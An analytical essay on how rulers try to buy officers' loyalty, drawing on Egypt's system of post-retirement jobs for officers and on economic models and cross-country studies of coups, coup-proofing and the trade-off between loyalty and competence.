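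### A post after retirement

Egyptian officers can hope for a second career, but they do not own shares in the military's businesses. In *Above the State*, a paper for the Carnegie Middle East Center, Sayigh (2012) described an exchange that took shape after 1991, when Mubarak began to privatise state companies. Officers accepted fairly poor pay and stayed out of politics while they served. In return, the state gave them jobs in ministries, local government or state-owned companies when they retired. The Egyptian political scientist Samer Soliman called this a "loyalty allowance".

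These jobs are separate from the businesses the military itself owns. Sayigh has counted around twenty companies under the Ministry of Military Production and another dozen or so under the Arab Organization for Industrialization, and defence ministry agencies run more. These businesses build roads, sell food and make household appliances. Some of their income is believed to pay for officers' housing and allowances.

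Estimates of the military's share of Egypt's economy run from 1% to 60%. Time quoted an American specialist who put it at 10% to 15% in 2011. Sayigh (2019), in *Owners of the Republic*, thought the official figures of 1% to 2% of national output were roughly right for companies and agencies that the military formally owns. He argued that the higher estimates wrongly include the many civilian bodies that retired officers manage but the military does not own. Those bodies supply most of the jobs. In 2018, retired officers were heads, deputy heads or board members of 40 of the 72 public authorities that Sayigh surveyed.

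The figures for 2011 and 2012 show how much a post could be worth.

| Position | Reported monthly income |
|---|---|
| Junior or middle-ranking officer in service | $333–414 |
| Retired major general, pension only | Up to $500 |
| Retired officer working as an adviser or consultant | $1,000–4,670, plus allowances of about $1,670 |
| Retired officer in one of the most privileged posts | $16,670–166,670 |

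The highest income figures come from reports by whistle-blowing officers, and MERIP's *Why the Egyptian Army Didn’t Shoot* (2013) gives a maximum half as large for seats on company boards. Even the low end of the highest range is 33 times a major general's full pension. A 1992 law also limits an officer's pension to his basic pay at retirement, so a second job is close to a necessity.

### How the prospect disciplines serving officers

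The selection begins long before retirement. Former officers told Sayigh that the army does not promote anyone it regards as political or untrustworthy beyond the rank of major, so those officers leave by their early forties. Those who rise further accept years of modest pay as lieutenant colonels, colonels and brigadiers because they expect their turn at a post after retirement. Brigadiers automatically become major generals on the day they retire, which raises their pension and qualifies them for better posts. The best jobs go to those their superiors consider most loyal.

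This resembles the trust fund of unpaid wages that Akerlof and Katz described, except that in Egypt nobody records the balance. The officer has no grant agreement or vesting schedule, and with few exceptions no law entitles him to a post. His superiors therefore do not need a clawback clause. If they doubt him, they can give him a worse job in a remote place, or no job, without stating a reason.

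The uncertainty continues after retirement. Many retirees work in uniform on six-month "call-up" contracts, which the military can renew for up to ten years, and sometimes longer. Vesting makes an employee's position safer over time, but a retired general on these contracts remains just as exposed however long he stays. The defence minister can also grant officers lifetime use of a beach chalet and later withdraw it.

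Retired officers remain subject to military courts as well. A senior officer always heads the Administrative Monitoring Authority, the state's main anti-corruption agency, and several hundred officers staff it. According to Sayigh, the military can use its influence there to have retirees investigated if they diverge from its preferences. Some posts, such as those that license marble quarries, offer easy opportunities for bribes, and retirees who have taken bribes have more to fear from an investigation. In May 2011 the ruling generals gave military prosecutors the main say over whether officers accused of illicit gains would face a military or a civilian court, which protects retirees as long as the military wants to protect them.

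No single person controls all these rewards. The president appoints provincial governors, and from the 1990s between half and four-fifths of them at any time came from the military. The military's top commanders and the defence ministry assign posts in military companies and clubs. The process is more haphazard for most other retirees, with the monitoring authority sending ministers lists of officers who want work. Sayigh's account thus weakens the idea of a precisely calibrated loyalty scheme, because most retirees receive a modest second salary and only officers near the top have much to gain or lose from which post they get.

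Egypt's presidents knew that officers might become loyal to whoever handed out jobs. In the 1960s the defence minister, Abdel Hakim Amer, used appointments to build his own following, which made him a rival to President Nasser. President Mubarak dismissed a popular defence minister, Abdul-Halim Abu-Ghazalah, in 1989. Two years later he gave the post to Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, whom some Egyptian officers privately called "Mubarak's poodle". Tantawi held the post for twenty years.

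### The generals let Mubarak fall

Protests against Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. The police fought the demonstrators for four days, and at least 846 people, mostly civilians, died in the uprising. The army left its barracks on Mubarak's orders, and only after the police lines collapsed. On 2 February his supporters attacked the crowd in Cairo's Tahrir Square with whips and clubs while soldiers stood by. On 11 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, made up of Tantawi and the other top commanders, announced it was taking charge of the country.

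There are two explanations for why the generals did not save Mubarak, and both may be partly right. In a MERIP article, the political scientist Hicham Bou Nassif argued that the top commanders stayed loyal until it became clear that only a massacre would clear the square, and they had to consider whether their men would obey. Mubarak's rewards went to generals, while the junior and middle-ranking officers who would have had to carry out the order earned about as much as a Cairo taxi driver, and some could not afford to marry. One colonel told protesters he would cut off his own hands before firing a bullet, and a major publicly joined the uprising on 10 February.

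The evidence for that fear is indirect, since the generals never gave the order. Bou Nassif relied partly on interviews with retired generals, who had reason to describe the army as unwilling to kill civilians. One told him that Egyptian officers were not psychologically prepared for it. But in July 2013, five days after the army removed Morsi, soldiers killed dozens of his supporters outside a Republican Guard building in Cairo. If soldiers would have refused to shoot in 2011, it was probably because of who the protesters were and on whose behalf the soldiers would have been shooting. Later events do support the idea that junior officers were discontented. In October 2011 about 500 junior and middle-ranking officers protested in Alexandria over low wages and harsh treatment, and the council responded by speeding up promotions. It also gave extra pay when crowds returned to Tahrir Square.

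Sayigh put more weight on the generals' own interests. At worst, he wrote, the council removed Mubarak to prevent a deeper revolution and protect itself. The officers already distrusted Mubarak's succession plans. His son Gamal, a civilian with close ties to businessmen, seemed likely to follow him, and the generals wanted the next president to be one of their own. Some of them may have seen the protests as a chance to settle the succession.

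On either account, the generals' stake gave them little reason to defend Mubarak to the end. They could keep their posts, contracts and companies without him, because these depended on the army's influence in the state. They might have lost them all if an order to shoot had split the army. The generals depended on officers who received very little, so the generous payments to top commanders did not protect the president from those officers' discontent.

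### Morsi's year in office

Morsi, a member of the Muslim Brotherhood, became president in June 2012. He seems to have tried to keep the army's support as earlier presidents had, by giving retired officers state jobs. A well-connected source sympathetic to his government told Sayigh that the number of newly retired officers placed in such jobs rose from 400–500 a year to about 4,000 during Morsi's single year in power. Sayigh could not confirm the figure, and a supporter of Morsi might exaggerate it to show how ungrateful the army had been. If it is even roughly right, no earlier president had given retired officers so many jobs in so short a time.

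The army, led by Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defence minister Morsi had appointed, removed Morsi on 3 July 2013 after mass protests. According to Sayigh, the army had decided in March that it could not coexist with the Brotherhood, during a dispute over who would control development along the Suez Canal. Morsi's government partly gave way, and in May members of the Supreme Council said the revised plan met their security concerns, but the concession apparently came too late.

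One reason is that officers did not regard the posts as a gift from Morsi. Sayigh found that since the 1980s senior officers had come to treat the military's businesses and its access to state jobs as an entitlement. In 2012 Major General Mahmoud Nasr, the assistant defence minister for finance, warned publicly that the armed forces would let nobody interfere with their ventures. Morsi also could not credibly threaten to take the posts away, because trying to would have turned the whole officer corps against him.

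Ideology also played a part, and payment could not easily have offset it. For decades the military academy had rejected applicants with a close relative who belonged to or sympathised with the Brotherhood, so the officers Morsi was trying to win over had been screened for family ties to his own movement.

The army benefited from Morsi's removal, though this does not prove that money was its motive. The budget of the agency that runs its discount stores rose from 679 million Egyptian pounds in the last budget Morsi approved to 1 billion in the next. After Sisi became president in 2014, he put the defence ministry in charge of expanding the Suez Canal. In 2016 parliament let him extend the service of selected major generals by four years beyond the normal retirement age of 58. Mubarak had rewarded favoured commanders in much the same way. Tantawi and several other members of the council that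 replaced Mubarak in 2011 were well past retirement age, and Sayigh attributed their long careers to their loyalty to him.

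## Whether paying officers buys loyalty: models and cross-country studies

Morsi may have given Egypt's officers more state jobs than any president before him, yet they removed him within a year. One case cannot show whether paying officers usually fails to buy loyalty. Economists have modelled what it would take to keep officers from joining a coup, and both economists and political scientists have compared the records of many countries.

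### When a coup is worth the risk

An officer who stays out of a coup keeps his pay. If he joins one, he gambles that pay for a share of power. He refrains as long as

w/(1 − δ) ≥ q × R,

where w is his yearly pay under the ruler, δ is the weight he puts on next year compared with this one, q is the chance that the coup succeeds and R is the prize if it does. The left side is the value today of receiving the pay every year. With w = 1 and δ = 0.9, the payments are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

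If a successful coup would bring an officer a prize worth 30 years' pay, a 30% chance of success makes joining worth 9 years' pay, and he stays loyal. At 40%, joining is worth 12 years' pay, so he joins. The tipping point is a one-in-three chance, where joining is worth 10 years' pay, the same as staying loyal. This resembles the inequality for silence, but the uncertain quantity is now the reward for disloyalty instead of the punishment.

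A ruler facing officers who rate their chances at 40% could increase their pay by a fifth, which raises the left side to 12. He could instead lower q by dividing and watching the army, as the regimes Quinlivan studied did.

The condition also depends on whether the officer expects the pay to continue. If he thinks there is a 20% chance each year that it will stop for good, the weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the same salary is worth only about 3.6. He would then join a coup with a 12% chance of success, and the ruler would have to pay him 2.8 times as much to restore the old tipping point.

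### Why officers may not believe a promise

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country with a rich elite, a poorer majority and an army recruited from that majority. The elite start in power and can build the army to keep the majority from taking over, but an army strong enough for that can also seize power. If a coup fails, the country becomes a democracy and the soldiers return to ordinary work without further punishment.

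An elite that relies on repression needs its army every year, so soldiers can expect their pay to continue. In the basic model the army's only job is repression, so a new democracy that inherits the army has no use for it. Soldiers won't believe a promise of years of high pay, because the government would gain by disbanding them at the first opportunity. The government therefore has only the one year before it can reform the army in which to compensate them for giving up the chance to rule.

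The size of the difference shows up with numbers. Suppose an ordinary worker in a democracy has an income of 1 a year, soldiers who seized power could pay themselves 4, and δ is 0.9. The model's two no-coup conditions then require these wages:

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Yearly wage under the elite | Wage in a new democracy's first year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 2.70 |
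| 30% | 1.71 | 8.10 |

The new democracy cannot pay 8.1. Even if it taxed as heavily as it could and spent everything on soldiers, it would have only 4 per soldier, the same amount they could take as dictators. With these numbers, it can prevent a coup only if the chance of success is below about 15%. Otherwise the soldiers attempt one, although the disruption harms the whole economy and both sides would have been better off if the government could make a binding promise.

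Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from this that a foreign enemy can make a young democracy safer, because a government that needs its army for defence can credibly promise to keep paying it. Having no army also solves the problem. Costa Rica disbanded its forces in 1949 and became the most stable democracy in Latin America, while Guatemala and El Salvador, whose elites had built armies to repress the poor, fell under military dictatorships. But Costa Rica was also a more equal society, which may explain its stability as much as the lack of an army does.

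Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, studied a civilian government that knows a strong army might later overthrow it. As Amegashie (2014), in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn*, summarises their two-period model, a ruler who can commit to the second period's pay will offer enough to keep the army loyal. A ruler who cannot commit keeps the army small instead, which makes a coup less likely to succeed but weakens the country's defence.

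Both models treat the army as a single decision-maker. Acemoglu and colleagues have a commander decide for all the soldiers, who earn the same wage, but acknowledge that in practice senior officers are more likely to get the money. Egypt in 2011 suggests why this matters, because the generals had been paid well but the officers they would have had to order to shoot had not.

### Defending the ruler

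A ruler also needs officers to protect him from other people who try to remove him, and pay high enough to prevent a coup may not be enough to secure that protection. In Amegashie's model, the army can overthrow the autocrat in each period. If it does not and the citizens revolt, it chooses whether to fight them, and fighting is costly.

The army fights if the amount by which its support lowers the autocrat's chance of falling, multiplied by what the army would lose if he fell, exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose its support would cut his chance of falling from 60% to 20%, and fighting costs the equivalent of two years' pay. His survival must then be worth more than five years' pay to the army. If its support would cut the chance only to 40%, his survival must be worth more than ten years' pay. A less effective army can therefore be more expensive to keep loyal, whereas in the other models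 a stronger army extracts more.

Amegashie also found that better prospects in a democracy can hurt citizens. In his model the country's wealth is fixed, so the more of it citizens would receive after a revolution, the less soldiers would receive. Soldiers then have more to lose from the autocrat's fall, and he can buy their support for less.

His example of an army that would neither stage a coup nor fight for the ruler is Egypt in 2011. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* offers a reason for such behaviour that has little to do with pay levels. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have less to lose when a ruler falls. By that argument, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime. That would fit the Egyptian generals, who expected to keep their businesses without Mubarak and were much more hostile to the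 Muslim Brotherhood.

### What the coup data show

In *Coup Traps*, a study of why Africa has so many coups, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found that coups and civil wars have similar causes, chiefly low income and weak growth. This is consistent with the no-coup condition, because a poor country pays its officers little and a stagnant one cannot promise them more later. It is equally consistent with poor states being easier to overthrow. Economic inequality was not a significant influence, although Acemoglu and colleagues predict that it encourages coups in new democracies that inherit a strong army. A study of African coups in general is only a loose test of that prediction.

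Comparing coup rates with military budgets can be misleading, because rulers who fear a coup spend more. For example, 100 safe countries might spend 2% of national income on their armies and have one coup a year between them. Another 100 countries might be more prone to coups and have ten a year at that level of spending, so their rulers spend 4% and cut the number to five. The extra spending has halved the risk, but the high spenders still have five times as many coups as the low spenders, and a reader who compared only those totals might conclude that paying armies causes coups.

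In *Grand extortion*, Collier and Hoeffler model the army as a protection racket, in which the army can threaten a coup and the government can respond with money. Using one global data set and one for Africa, they found that governments in countries with a low risk of coups responded to that risk by cutting military spending. Extortion should be more common where the underlying risk is high. If so, military budgets partly reflect governments' fear of coups.

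Gabriel Leon tried to separate the two directions of causation in a 2014 paper in *Public Choice*. According to Econlib (2016), he had data on successful and failed coups in 153 countries between 1963 and 1999, and followed each country over time. He found that coups were more likely when military spending was low as a share of national income.

To deal with reverse causation, Leon compared changes in military budgets after successful and failed coups. If luck largely decides which attempts succeed, the two groups of countries are otherwise alike, and any difference in later spending must come from the coup's success. Spending rose more after successful coups, and Leon concluded that armies may stage coups partly to increase their funding. This is the best evidence in this literature that money matters to the decision, but it depends on the assumption about luck. An unusually united army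 might be better both at seizing power and at raising its own budget afterwards.

Bove and Nisticò (2014), in *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, studied the same effect using synthetic control. For a country that had a coup, this method combines other countries into a weighted average that matches that country's military spending before the coup. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. They too found that coups, especially successful ones, raise military spending. Their method depends on how well the weighted average would have tracked the country's spending without the coup, but it does not need Leon's assumption that luck decides the outcome.

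Neither result shows that a bigger budget is a safe way to prevent coups. In *Soldiers or Politicians?*, Leon (2014) modelled countries with weak institutions and showed that military spending helps them win wars but also makes coups more likely to succeed. The officer in the earlier example earned 1 and had a 30% chance of winning a prize of 30 in a coup. Suppose a budget increase raises his pay to 1.2 and also buys the army enough vehicles and radios to raise that chance to 45%. Staying loyal is then worth 12 and a coup 13.5, so an officer who was loyal before the increase no longer is. A ruler who wants to buy loyalty should therefore spend on salaries rather than tanks. Amegashie likewise argues that the composition of military spending may matter as much as the total.

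*Coups and Conflict*, Powell's 2012 doctoral dissertation, found that coup-proofing prevents coups. His "structural" measures include manipulating military finances and maintaining armed forces that counterbalance the regular army, so part of the effect comes from making a coup harder to carry out, whatever officers earn. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* had concluded that the risk of a coup stays high in the Middle East and North Africa despite such measures. Both findings can be true because the rulers most at risk of a coup have the most reason to take precautions, and their countries may remain riskier than average even if the precautions work.

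### Expectations of who will win

In *Seizing power* (2014), Singh argued that officers largely create q themselves, whereas the no-coup condition treats it as a fact they can estimate. He assembled data on 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game in which each officer mainly wants to be on the same side as everyone else. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

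Plotters therefore succeed by making victory look inevitable. Singh treats coups from the top, middle and bottom of the military separately because rank affects how plotters can create that impression. Generals can use their authority to bring other commanders into line, while colonels are more likely to need a radio station to persuade them.

A battalion commander learns that a coup is under way. His career is worth 10 to him if he ends up on the winning side and nothing if he does not. With no other reason to prefer either side, he joins the plotters once he thinks they have more than an even chance of winning. If the ruler has been giving him extra benefits worth 2, which the plotters would not continue, he stays loyal until he puts their chance above 55%. Benefits worth 10, which double what he has to lose, raise that threshold to 67%. A broadcast announcing that the capital has fallen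 may raise his estimate from 20% to 80% within minutes, and he then joins the plotters even with the larger benefits.

Payments can still affect a coup before it starts, when a plotter has to find the first few people willing to take the risk. They may also deter officers from joining, because an officer who knows that the others are well paid expects them to stay loyal and sees less point in moving against the ruler. Missed payments could undermine a ruler by making officers expect others to defect. They did not do so in Myanmar, perhaps because each soldier expected the others to stay. OpenAI's staff faced a milder version of the commander's choice in November 2023, when each signature made the letter safer for others to sign.

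Singh's explanation is mainly about why some coup attempts succeed and others fail, while the pay models and Leon's data concern whether officers make an attempt at all, so the two compete less directly than they may seem to. Singh's interviews also have limits. Many of them took place in Ghana, according to Mitchell Sutton, a strategic analyst who praised the book's data, and people who took part in a coup may misremember how inevitable its outcome looked at the time. Still, the argument exposes a weakness in models with a single commander. Well-paid officers may desert a ruler in a morning, and underpaid officers who all want him gone may do nothing for years because nobody dares to move first.

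### Loyal or able

A ruler can also choose subordinates who are less likely to betray him. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, explained why weak rulers often choose mediocre ones. In their model, a vizier (a chief minister to a Muslim ruler) decides whether to side with people plotting against his master. An able vizier is better at telling which plotters are likely to win.

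Suppose a vizier's post is worth 10 to him, and he would receive 15 for joining a plot that succeeds and nothing for joining one that fails. Half of all plots have an 80% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. An able vizier can recognise the strong plots and joins them, because 80% of 15 is 12. A mediocre vizier cannot tell the plots apart, so he gives each a 45% chance, values joining at 6.75, and always stays loyal. The two are paid the same and are equally fond of the ruler, but the mediocre one is safer to employ because he cannot tell when a plot is likely to succeed.

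A secure ruler, who faces few strong plots, can risk appointing an able vizier, but a weak ruler can't, although he probably needs good advice more. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the work a "toy model", useful for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts.

Threats do not solve the weak ruler's problem, because he can punish a traitor only if he survives. If the penalty for a failed betrayal is as bad as losing ten years' pay, a vizier faces an expected penalty of nine years' pay for a plot with a 10% chance of success, but only two years' pay for one with an 80% chance. The threat is therefore strongest against the plots least likely to succeed. Rewards that only this ruler would pay have the same weakness, because a vizier who expects him to fall expects them to end.

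Egorov and Sonin's later model, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, describes how the problem can reinforce itself. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence when he appoints people. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance to stop a disastrous decision.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, a subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate with a poor outside option, meaning poor prospects after the dictator falls, works harder to keep him in power. Able people tend to have better outside options, so they tend to be less loyal.

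Suppose a dictator's finance minister holds a post worth 10. He is good enough that any new ruler would probably keep him, in a position worth 8, so he would lose only 2 if the dictator fell. A crony in the same post, whom nobody else would employ, would be left with 1 and so would lose 9. The dictator could give the able minister an equally strong reason to protect him by making the post worth 17, or 70% more. Hiring the crony is cheaper, and it is cheaper still to ruin a subordinate's outside options, for example by involving him in crimes that a new government would prosecute. Myanmar's soldiers likewise had few safe places to go.

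Both models leave out the possibility that the subordinate wants to rule. Gehlbach has described a paper he is writing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the subordinate can try to replace the ruler through a palace or military coup. An able subordinate may then be dangerous even if he has no outside plotters to join.

### The cost in war

If rulers trade competence for loyalty, armies that they have coup-proofed should fight worse. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested this in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*. They argued that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. In their analysis, the more a country coup-proofs relative to its enemy, the worse it performs on the battlefield.

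Narang and Talmadge compiled a new data set on wartime relations between governments and armies for *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*. They found that states whose regimes engage in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, as were states that give their armies a significant internal role. Both results held after controlling for regime type and material strength, so they do not simply reflect poor dictatorships having fewer weapons. Some other weakness, such as a generally incompetent government, could still cause both the coup-proofing and the defeats.

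Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argued that the ways a ruler controls his army also weaken it. A second armed force takes money and equipment from the regular one, and the two struggle to coordinate, which makes a coup harder to organise and a war harder to fight. In his dissertation, Powell also found that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting disputes with other states. Authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had done a lot of coup-proofing and still ran a high risk of a coup. A ruler who fears his officers more than the rebels may tolerate the rebels.

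Government troops tend to fight worse the further they are from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) argues that the size of this effect depends on how heavily the ruler has counterbalanced his army.

Good pay is probably the part of coup-proofing that least harms an army's ability to fight. An officer with a decent salary can train and lead as well as an underpaid one, and may be less inclined to take a second job. Most of the harm these studies describe comes from dividing the forces and cutting communication between them. Payment harms competence when superiors award it based on how loyal they think each officer is, as Egypt's did with posts after retirement. Officers then have a reason to avoid the independent judgement they would need in a war.
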